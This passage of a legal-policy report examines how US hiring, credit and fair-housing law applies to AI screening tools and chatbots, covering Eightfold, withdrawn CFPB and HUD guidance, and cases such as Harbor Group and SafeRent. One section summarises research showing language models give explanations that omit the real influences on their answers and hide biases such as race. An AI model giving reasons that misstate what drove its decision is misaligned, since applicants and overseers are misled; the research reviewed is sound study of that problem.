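The withdrawal could hurt the plaintiffs more on damages. The $100 minimum applies only to wilful violations, and in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a company does not act wilfully if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear provision that courts and agencies have not clearly rejected. The plaintiffs cite the circular as guidance that Eightfold knew or should have known about, but the applications they describe in detail date from July and December 2025, after the bureau withdrew it. If any violations were not wilful, applicants would have to prove the harm the missing notices caused them, so Eightfold could lose on the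 definitions and still pay little.

### Outside data, résumés and chat models

The act most clearly covers a vendor that looks for information about applicants and sells employers the result. In 2012 the FTC reached an $800,000 settlement with Spokeo, which had compiled profiles of people from online and offline sources and marketed them to recruiters. A company that used a language model to search the web for each applicant and write an assessment would closely resemble Spokeo, because the employer would still receive facts that neither it nor the applicant had supplied.

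A vendor that scores only what the applicant sent has a stronger defence. Suppose its product gives a language model the résumé and the job advertisement, returns a score and deletes both documents. The act could still cover the vendor, since "assembling *or* evaluating" does not require outside data, but its position is close to Fannie Mae's in *Zabriskie*. If the vendor uses an off-the-shelf model that nobody trained to assess workers, even the withdrawn circular's examples don't clearly cover it. The applicant also loses less if the act doesn't apply, because she already knows what is in her résumé, though she still can't see the score or what the model misread.

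The act is even less likely to apply when a recruiter pastes 200 résumés into a general chat model. The developer charges for the service, and its model evaluates the applicants, but the developer did not build the service to provide reports on them. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), the Second Circuit held that a company is a reporting agency only if it specifically intends to supply consumer reports. Thomson Reuters sold access to a large database of public records, and its customers had to agree not to use it for hiring. One customer did so anyway, and Thomson Reuters was not liable under the act.

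A recruiter might also type an applicant's name and ask the model for information about her. The answer may combine training data with pages from a web search, so the model is gathering information from outside sources as well as evaluating it. This is in substance a background check, but the developer's purpose is still general, so *Kidd* would probably protect the developer.

A developer could lose that protection through its marketing. In 2013 the FTC acted against Filiquarian, a company whose phone apps searched criminal records. Filiquarian stated in its small print that customers should not use the results for hiring, but it had advertised the apps for checking prospective employees. A chat model's developer that sold a "candidate research" feature would have the same problem, even if its usage policy prohibited using the results for hiring.

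If the developer is not a reporting agency, the model's answer is not a consumer report, because only an agency can issue one. The act then doesn't require the employer to make a disclosure to the applicant, get her authorisation, give her a copy or notify her. Asking the model doesn't make the employer an agency, because it isn't supplying the answer to anyone else. A recruiter who pays a background-check company must tell the applicant before rejecting her over a criminal record, but the act doesn't require this of a recruiter who got the accusation from a chat model. The seven-year limit on most old information doesn't apply to the chat model either.

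### Disputing a score that changes

A right to dispute works well for correcting mistakes in the information behind a score. If Eightfold's records omitted Kistler's most recent job, she could have it added and the score recalculated. The plaintiffs do not allege that the Match Score varies between runs. A system that compares embeddings and feeds them to a trained predictor normally gives the same result for the same inputs until the vendor updates it or the employer changes the job profile.

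A chat model can give the same résumé different scores on different runs. Suppose a vendor's product uses such a model, the employer reads only applications that score 4 or more, and one woman's résumé reaches 4 in 40% of runs. She scored 3.5 and disputes it. If the vendor investigates by running the résumé again, she has a 40% chance of passing even though nobody has corrected anything. An identical applicant who did not complain stays rejected.

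Suppose instead that the vendor's file did omit a job, and that adding it raises her chance of reaching 4 from 40% to 60%. A single new run after the correction would still leave her below the cut-off four times in ten.

She may also be unable to dispute the score itself. The Second and Eleventh Circuits have limited inaccuracy claims to information that is objectively and readily verifiable, which a prediction of job success is not. The vendor could also argue that its report was accurate because the system did give her a 3.5. Her best reply is that misleading information can count as inaccurate, a position the Ninth Circuit accepts. An employer that sees "3.5" beside one name and "4" beside another will assume that the difference reflects the applicants rather than variation between runs of the system.

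The duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy may suit this problem better, because it applies before anyone complains. A vendor that knows its scores vary could run each résumé many times and report the average with its usual range. That costs more, but a vendor that reported a single run without testing for variation would struggle to defend its procedures as reasonable.

If the model that scored her has been retired, an explanation under the GDPR is harder to get. The retirement could help her under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, though, because a consumer reporting agency must delete disputed information that it cannot verify. She would first have to persuade a court that the score is the kind of information she can dispute.

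She would also need to see the score. The act lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their files, so the vendor might give her the facts and their sources but not the score. The employer's copy of the report would include it, which makes the right to notice before rejection more useful than requesting her file. But the employer may wait only about a week before rejecting her, while the vendor has 30 days to investigate. The act doesn't require the employer to keep the job open or to reconsider her application if the score goes up.

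## Credit refusals: giving reasons when a language model took part

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers Eightfold only if Eightfold's scores are consumer reports. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act avoids that kind of dispute because its duty to give reasons falls on the lender, whatever software the lender used and whoever built it. For decades lenders have been able to get their reasons from a scorecard, but a loan officer who pastes an application into a chat model doesn't have one.

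### What the refusal letter must contain

Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives examples of reasons a refused applicant should learn, such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of employment. An applicant who knows the reason can correct a mistake or try to improve their finances. Congress also expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions.

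Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice. For consumer loans, the notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender must give its principal reasons, and they must be specific. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed a qualifying score.

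The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes official comments on it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It does not have to list every factor either, since the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. But a lender with a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd.

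Unlike the EU right to an explanation of an automated decision, this duty to give reasons applies regardless of how much a person contributed to the decision. A lender must send the applicant the same letter whether a loan officer reviewed the full application or software refused it automatically, so the lender cannot avoid the duty by adding a token reviewer.

### Reasons from a scorecard

Suppose a lender's scorecard awards points for four factors, and an applicant scores 135 when the pass mark is 200. Under the CFPB's comments, the lender can choose the reasons to give in the refusal letter in either of two ways. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with those of people who only just passed, or with those of everyone who applied.

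| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| Card balances | 20 | 50 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 35 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| Recent credit applications | 40 | 42 | 2 | 47 | 7 |
| Total | 135 | 202 | 67 | 230 | 95 |

Card balances rank first under both methods. Time in the current job ranks second if the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, but payment history ranks second if the comparison is with all applicants. A lender that lists two reasons would therefore send a different letter depending on its method. Both letters would comply and would name factors on which this applicant scored badly.

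So the choice of reasons is partly a convention, but anyone at the lender can check the arithmetic, because the scorecard has a fixed list of factors, each with a number, and the numbers add up to the score. Lenders with more complex statistical models often use approximation methods to divide a score among its inputs. The results are less certain, but these lenders still have a list of inputs to work from.

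### Reasons from a folder of documents

Suppose a loan officer gives a chat model the application form, three months of bank statements and a letter in which the applicant explains a recent change of job. The model recommends refusing the loan but assigns no points to any factor, so the lender has no shortfalls to compare. The lender can't calculate an average for each factor either, because the recommendation may depend on an overdraft in one file and a misspelt employer's name in the next.

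Regulation B treats a system for evaluating applicants as a credit scoring system if it is derived from data on borrowers and validated statistically, and as "judgmental" otherwise. A general chat model is almost certainly judgmental. If it is, the lender's reasons for refusing credit must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". An officer who reads the file and reaches an independent view can state those factors, but one who simply follows the model has reviewed very little. Telling the applicant that "our software advised against the loan" is no more specific than saying that they missed a qualifying score.

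The CFPB's comment on lenders that combine scoring with human judgment suggests a way to handle this, by requiring that the reasons come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score leads to a refusal, the lender must give factors used in the scoring. If the application passes scoring but an officer refuses it, the lender must give the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a grey area and an officer refuses the loan after a review, the lender must give reasons from both stages. By analogy, a lender whose chat model screens out applications before an officer sees them would have to give the reasons the model rejected them.

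The lender could look for those reasons by changing the applicant's file and running the model again. Suppose the model recommends approval in 10 out of 100 runs on the original file. Removing the overdrafts raises that number to 30, lengthening the applicant's time in the job raises it to 25, and making both changes raises it to 90. The two factors matter much more together than separately, but the lender can address this by listing both as reasons.

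A factor that nobody thought to test is a bigger problem. If rewriting the applicant's letter in more formal English, with the same facts, raised approvals to 45, the wording would have a larger effect than either of the other changes alone. An accurate notice would then have to mention the wording, which few lenders would want to do.

A lender can avoid much of this by using the model only to read the documents and fill in a form with the applicant's income, overdrafts and months in the job. A conventional scorecard could then score the form, and the letter would give factors that the lender had scored. The model might still misread a document, for example by missing one of two salaries. But the letter would list income as a reason, so an applicant with two salaries would know to complain.

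The regulation also requires lenders to keep for 25 months the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application. That information plausibly includes a prompt and the model's answer.

### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with models so complex that a lender can't accurately identify its reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB said lenders may not use a model for credit decisions if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB acknowledged that some lenders explain their models afterwards with methods that approximate them, but said those lenders must be able to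 check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that a lender could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample refusal forms if the listed reasons misstated its actual reasons. The CFPB also wanted more detail than lenders usually give. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be a specific enough reason.

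The CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*. Acting Director Russell Vought gave the same three reasons for all 67: the CFPB would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the CFPB has since archived its web page for the second circular.

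The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute, the regulation and the official comments. Withdrawing the circulars changed none of these, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in NCLC (2025). The comments already required lenders to give the factors they had actually considered, and an older comment on the sample forms ruled out "simply checking the closest identifiable factor". A court can therefore hold, without citing either circular, that complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty.

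The withdrawal matters more for how detailed the reasons must be. The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the second circular conflicted with existing law and that the CFPB had issued it without public input. The objection is weak on the checklist, because the older comment covers it. It is stronger on "purchasing history", because a lender that may write "length of residence" without elaborating can argue that it may be equally brief about spending. A lender using a chat model could now try giving "information in your bank statements" as a reason, which would tell the applicant almost nothing.

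Enforcement has also become less likely. The CFPB said that while it reviews the withdrawn guidance, it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from it. Applicants can still sue for their losses, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but they first have to suspect that the reasons in the refusal letter are wrong.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

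A language model's reasons for recommending against a loan comply with the regulation only if they accurately describe what led to the recommendation. Asking the model for them afterwards is the quickest way to fill in the letter, and it will produce specific, relevant and well-written reasons. However, it will have only the file and its earlier answer to work from, with no record of the calculation behind its recommendation.

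Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding something to the prompt to influence the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave two chat models multiple-choice questions and nudged them towards a wrong answer, for example by adding that the user thought the answer was A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed that supported the nudged answers, only one mentioned the nudge.

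Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also leave a lot out. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models questions with and without a hint, kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lender can't assume a detailed explanation is honest. Further training on difficult problems raised the rate of mentions at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

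Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. The research group METR repeated this kind of experiment with hints that required some calculation to use, and the written reasoning almost always showed the calculation. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether it is shorter. A model that says yes to both has justified at least one answer with reasons that did not produce it. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it wrote out its reasoning first. This test catches only contradictions, so a model that consistently marked down applicants with certain surnames would pass it.

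These findings are compatible because some influences are more likely than others to appear in a model's written reasoning. Comparing an applicant's income with their debts takes some calculation, which the reasoning will probably show. A surname or a clumsy sentence can affect a recommendation without any calculation, and a model can easily leave it out. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such influences in decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their software changed one quality of an application at a time and flagged that quality if the decisions shifted but the models' reasoning did not mention it. Across six models, it flagged race and gender, which earlier studies had found, as well as English proficiency and the formality of the writing. The written reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment also left out race and sex.

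None of these researchers tested refusal letters, and several of the models are now old. But they measured the kind of failure that matters most under Regulation B, leaving out a principal reason. A lender that copies a model's explanation into its letters without testing it has little basis for believing the letters are accurate.

### Experiments with loan applications

Race could be an unstated influence on a loan decision. Bowen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in data from real American mortgage applications, then asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. At a credit score of 640, the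 main model, a version of GPT-4, approved about 95% of White applicants and fewer than 80% of Black ones, so it refused Black applicants at least four times as often. On average, Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher than White applicants to have the same chance of approval.

When the researchers told the model to use no bias, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank by about 60%. The same instruction may not work in a lender's own prompt, since similar ones failed with Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring prompts.

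Other researchers have found different patterns. Tamkin and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, tested Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision, including loans. Without corrective instructions, the model favoured women and non-White people and disfavoured older people. Azime and colleagues (2025) converted loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States into several text formats. The format affected the models' accuracy and the gaps between groups. Showing the models examples of past decisions made them more accurate but did not consistently make them fairer.

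Like the hiring experiments, these are weak evidence about any particular company. Bowen and colleagues also stated each applicant's race, whereas a real file is more likely to suggest it, for example through an address. That difference affects which legal claim a borrower could bring. If a model refuses a borrower because the file says "Black", the borrower could allege disparate treatment, but if it marks the borrower down for living in a certain neighbourhood, the borrower would normally have to allege disparate impact.

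### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

Regulation B recognised disparate impact from 1977, under the name "effects test". The CFPB (2026) removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July. The regulation now states that the act does not provide for one. The change follows President Trump's executive order against disparate impact.

The rule made two other changes. Regulation B still prohibits lenders from discouraging applications on grounds such as race, but the ban now covers only statements, including images, and not practices such as where a lender puts its branches. A statement breaks the ban only if the lender knows, or should know, that a reasonable person would take it to mean the lender will refuse credit or offer worse terms because of a protected trait. The rule also restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders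 can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). These restrictions apply to programmes that for-profit lenders offer or take part in (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

The CFPB justified removing the effects test mainly by the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on that act's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase that refers to results. The credit act has no equivalent phrase. The CFPB concluded that matching the regulation to the statute was more important than protecting anyone who had relied on the old rule.

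NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* relies mainly on the act's history. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments shows that Congress had *Griggs*, the Supreme Court's employment decision on disparate impact, in mind. Congress has amended the act several times since without objecting to the disparate-impact test, which the main federal regulators jointly endorsed in 1994. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, but adopted it as proposed.

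The CFPB's opponents have the stronger historical argument, but the text of the act supports the CFPB's reading, and the present Supreme Court usually gives text more weight than history. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the dispute will reach that court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. In the meantime, the rule does not settle what the act means, because courts no longer have to defer to the agency's reading. A borrower can still ask a judge to rule that the act covers disparate impact.

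A borrower who wins that argument may still recover nothing, because the act protects lenders from liability for anything they do in good faith that conforms to an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could therefore argue that it had no duty under the act to check its language model for unequal effects while the rule was in force.

Two groups of plaintiffs have asked courts to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington in May, also names as plaintiffs the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders test their models for discrimination. According to NCLC, the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB analysed the rule's costs badly and allowed only 32 days for comments, and that Vought had no authority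 to act as director. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, by which time the rule will have been in force for almost six months.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Boston on 29 October. NCLC, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), which cites evidence that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often even when their credit scores, incomes and loan sizes are similar. This evidence is a policy reason to keep the effects test, but the court has to decide whether the act allows the CFPB to remove it. Neither court had ruled by early December.

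### What borrowers can still claim

The rule did not change the adverse action notice, and intentional discrimination is still illegal. A lender may not use a neutral factor as a proxy for race if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by race. That condition is hard to meet with a language model, because if a chat model marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, probably nobody designed it to do so, and the lender may not know. The borrower has a better case if the lender finds out and does nothing, but the ruling on intent in *Mobley v. Workday* suggests that knowledge alone is not enough.

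The CFPB has long stated in its official comments that treating credit applicants differently on a prohibited basis is illegal, even without conscious intent. An applicant would therefore have a strong argument if they could show that a lender's model changed its answer when only the stated race changed, as in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues. The lender would reply that the CFPB now reads the act as covering only intentional discrimination, and that software has no intentions. No court appears to have decided this question.

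Borrowers can use the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other loans secured on a home. Disparate impact claims are still available under the Act because the Supreme Court recognised them, although the housing department proposed in January to repeal its own regulation on them. If a bank uses one chat model to advise on mortgages and car loans, and the model refuses Black applicants disproportionately for both, only the mortgage applicants have a secure federal claim for disparate impact. The Act doesn't cover age, so an older mortgage applicant whom the model marks down can't rely on it.

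Federal agencies are unlikely to help. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The states therefore matter more than before. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May.

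Massachusetts had already used its law against a lender over its software. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), published by the state's Attorney General on 10 July, describes a settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged that Earnest had not done enough to prevent its "AI underwriting models" from harming Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. These were conventional scoring models and rules, not language models. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), Earnest processed applications in three stages and applied "knockout rules", which automatically reject an applicant.

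The state objected to two factors in particular. Earnest had for a time scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It had also used immigration status as a knockout rule, which triggers an automatic refusal. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for discrimination, according to National Law Review, and that some refusal notices did not give accurate reasons. The last allegation is easy to assess when a lender has knockout rules, because the CFPB's comments require the lender to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic refusal.

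The settlement shows that a state can act without federal help, since the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* rests on the state's Consumer Protection Act. It is not a court's finding that Earnest broke the law. The settlement also required Earnest to set up a detailed system for governing its models, as DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains.

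The same investigation would be harder if Earnest had used a chat model. Investigators can find a college's default rate in a list of variables and a knockout rule in the software. An application given to a chat model includes the college's name, and the model may have learned the college's reputation in training, but nobody has written down whether that affects the result. The state would have to test the model by changing the college and running the application again.

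### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors also check that banks manage their models sensibly. From 2011, the main guidance was that banks should validate and monitor their models and examine products bought from vendors. The three main federal bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the new version in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

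The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. That definition fits a scorecard much better than a chat model's advice. If a bank uses a language model to fill in a form and a scorecard to score it, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model's step, where a new kind of mistake is most likely.

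The exclusion does not exempt banks from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its effect on banks is also limited, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for conventional models, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The regulators expect the guidance to be most useful to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. At the same time, the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

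The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. Until they issue something new, a bank that uses a chat model to advise its loan officers must decide for itself how to test the model. A bank that intends to put the model's reasons in its refusal letters would need to test the reasons as well as the recommendations.

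## Chatbots that speak to tenants and customers

American housing law can apply to what a landlord's chatbot tells a renter, even if the renter then gives up without applying, because the law covers what landlords tell people as well as whom they accept. A renter who never applied gets no refusal letter like the one a lender must send to a borrower it turns down.

### The voucher case against Harbor Group

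Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman who pays part of her rent with a federal housing voucher, commonly known as Section 8, tried to rent an apartment in Wheeling, a suburb of Chicago. The chatbot that acted as leasing assistant on the property manager's website told her that the company would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a local fair housing non-profit, which spent more than six months investigating the chatbot's answers at over 100 properties. In September 2023, she and Open Communities sued the manager, Harbor Group, and PERQ, which supplied the chatbot. According to Carey (2023), in *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination*, the complaint accused the companies of using the software to communicate a blanket "No Section 8" policy.

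The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status (mostly having children), but it doesn't protect voucher holders as such. The plaintiffs therefore relied on disparate impact by race. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) puts the Black share of voucher holders at 78% in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area.

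Suppose 1,000 people ask about apartments. Of the 300 who are Black, 78 have vouchers, as do 22 of the other 700. A ban on vouchers excludes 26% of the Black renters and about 3% of everyone else. This calculation doesn't require the landlord's records, because the chatbot has already stated the rule. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the plaintiffs are still trying to establish what the software did.

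The settlement left a weakness in the plaintiffs' theory untested. In *Knapp v. Eagle Property Management* (1995), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, held that a landlord's refusal to take part in the voucher programme could not support a disparate impact claim, because Congress had made participation voluntary. The plaintiffs' best answer was that Illinois landlords no longer had that choice, because state law has prohibited them from discriminating by source of income, including vouchers, since January 2023.

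Judge Sara Ellis signed a consent decree on 23 January 2024, according to Law360's *Harbor Group International*. Harbor agreed not to reject voucher holders solely because of their source of income. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that for two years Harbor had to send Open Communities data on voucher applications and denials in Illinois and seven other states. All eight states ban discrimination by source of income, so the reporting requirement followed state law more closely than the complaint's theory of racial discrimination. PERQ agreed not to supply "Bot responses that violate the FHA" by automatically denying housing to voucher applicants. Open Communities would help both companies write better answers and train Harbor's staff. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the amount they paid is confidential.

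Open Communities (2024) describes the software as "preprogrammed conversational artificial intelligence". The software detected that a renter had a voucher and then issued a standard refusal, which sounds more like a script than a language model composing each answer. This made the investigation easier, because Open Communities could get the same reply at one property after another, and the remedy easier, because PERQ could rewrite the script.

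A language model may give the right answer about vouchers most of the time, but if it wrongly turned away 2% of 5,000 voucher holders, 100 people would lose a chance to apply. A tester who opened 20 chats would probably not see the mistake. The landlord could also have a flawless written policy and not know that its chatbot was contradicting it.

### Refusals, statements and steering

Under the Fair Housing Act, a landlord may not refuse to rent or negotiate, or "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home, because of race or another protected trait. The Act also prohibits telling someone for that reason that an available home has been taken. A chatbot that offered viewings to people with English names but told people with Arabic names that the building was full would break these rules, even if no one had applied yet.

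The act separately bans statements about a sale or rental that indicate a preference or limitation based on a protected trait. Courts generally ask how an ordinary reader or listener would understand the words, so a claimant need not prove that the speaker meant to discriminate. In *Jancik v. HUD* (1995), the Seventh Circuit upheld a finding against an Illinois landlord who advertised for a "mature person" and asked callers about their race. The callers were testers, people who pose as renters to check for discrimination.

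This is the part of the act that best fits a language model. If a chatbot tells a mother that a building "suits professionals without children", that message is the whole violation, so she doesn't have to show what happened inside the model or whether other mothers got the same answer. The rule helps voucher holders less, because "no vouchers" doesn't mention a protected trait. A court would have to accept that an ordinary reader would understand it as a statement about race.

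Steering means directing people to different areas or buildings because of a protected trait. A letting agent who shows a White couple one neighbourhood and an equally wealthy Black couple another may be steering even if both couples find a home. In spring 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, told estate agents in a letter that unlawful steering requires intent. According to Cooley's *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition*, the letter says agents may discuss schools and crime if they do so equally and consistently, and that banning such conversations would raise free speech concerns.

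An agent can follow the advice to provide information equally by giving every client the same page of figures, but an agent who uses a language model can't be sure of following it. If the model mentions good schools to one client and low crime to another because of their names, the agent is not providing the information equally, even if nobody intended the difference.

A landlord can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that software wrote the answer. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court confirmed that the ordinary rules making employers liable for their staff and agents apply under the Fair Housing Act. No American court appears to have ruled on how those rules apply to a leasing chatbot, but a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling.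 Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

Testers are well suited to finding these violations. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue an agency that had falsely told her it had no apartments, even though she had not wanted one. A White tester, who had received accurate information, could not sue on that ground. Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), written by a lawyer who advises landlords, points out that chatbots make testing cheaper. Anyone can open a chat from home, repeat it under another name and keep the transcript.

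According to the same article, two people who ask a generative chatbot similar questions may get different levels of guidance depending on their phrasing. A landlord could therefore argue that a difference between two transcripts doesn't prove that race caused it. A tester would need many paired chats to show unequal help, as in the résumé experiments, although a single transcript is enough to show a discriminatory statement.

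### The tenant scores in SafeRent

The main settlement over tenant-scoring software came from a conventional discrimination lawsuit against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021. SafeRent gave her a score of 324, below the landlord's minimum of 443, and the landlord rejected her. She and others sued in 2022, arguing that the score relied on credit history and unrelated debts but ignored the voucher, which guaranteed much of the rent, and that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants.

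SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, argued that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to it because landlords made the decisions. In 2023 the court refused to dismiss the housing claims on that ground, and the company settled the following year for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. Under the settlement, for five years SafeRent may not show landlords a score for applicants who use housing vouchers or recommend accepting or rejecting them, according to WRE News' *$2.3 million settlement in AI screening discrimination lawsuit*.

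SafeRent's product scored applicants, and those below a cut-off were rejected, which is the kind of decision the older laws were written for. The company's lawyers could dispute which factors mattered and how much scores differed between groups. The remedy was also simple, because a company can stop showing a score. A landlord can also switch off a chatbot, but if it stays in use, the landlord has to keep checking what it writes.

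### What remains of the federal guidance

Two HUD documents dated 29 April 2024 explained how the Fair Housing Act applies to newer technology. One covered tenant screening, including the use of AI, and addressed criminal records, eviction records and credit history, according to NCLC's *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies*. The other covered housing and credit advertisements on digital platforms, where software determines who sees an advertisement.

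HUD withdrew the advertising guidance on 17 September 2025. In *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents*, Gibbs (2025) told staff that HUD would issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. HUD announced the withdrawal publicly more than six months later, in *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026). Neither document lists the screening guidance, and it is not among the 13 further documents in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026). HUD has therefore not withdrawn it by name, but a landlord would be unwise to rely on it to predict what HUD will now enforce.

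Two less prominent HUD withdrawals matter more to someone in Richardson's position: those of a February 2024 memorandum on testing for source-of-income discrimination and a November 2024 document on how civil rights laws apply to landlords' restrictions on vouchers. Neither document was binding, and the April notice says that people can still sue within two years of a violation. But HUD is now less likely to bring such a case itself. A September 2025 memo gives priority to clear evidence of intentional discrimination, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) and an earlier article on the same site together explain.

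On 14 January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its 2013 disparate impact regulations and leave the standards to the courts. A later HUD notice still described the repeal as a proposal. In August HUD also proposed to repeal its disparate impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers housing that receives federal money. Comments on that proposal closed on 9 October, according to *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* (Williams, 2026).

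Disparate impact claims in housing would survive the repeal of HUD's regulations, since they rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises landlords to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. But renters would lose the uniform framework that the regulations set for deciding such claims, and would depend more on their regional appeals court's rulings, such as *Knapp* for a voucher holder in Chicago.

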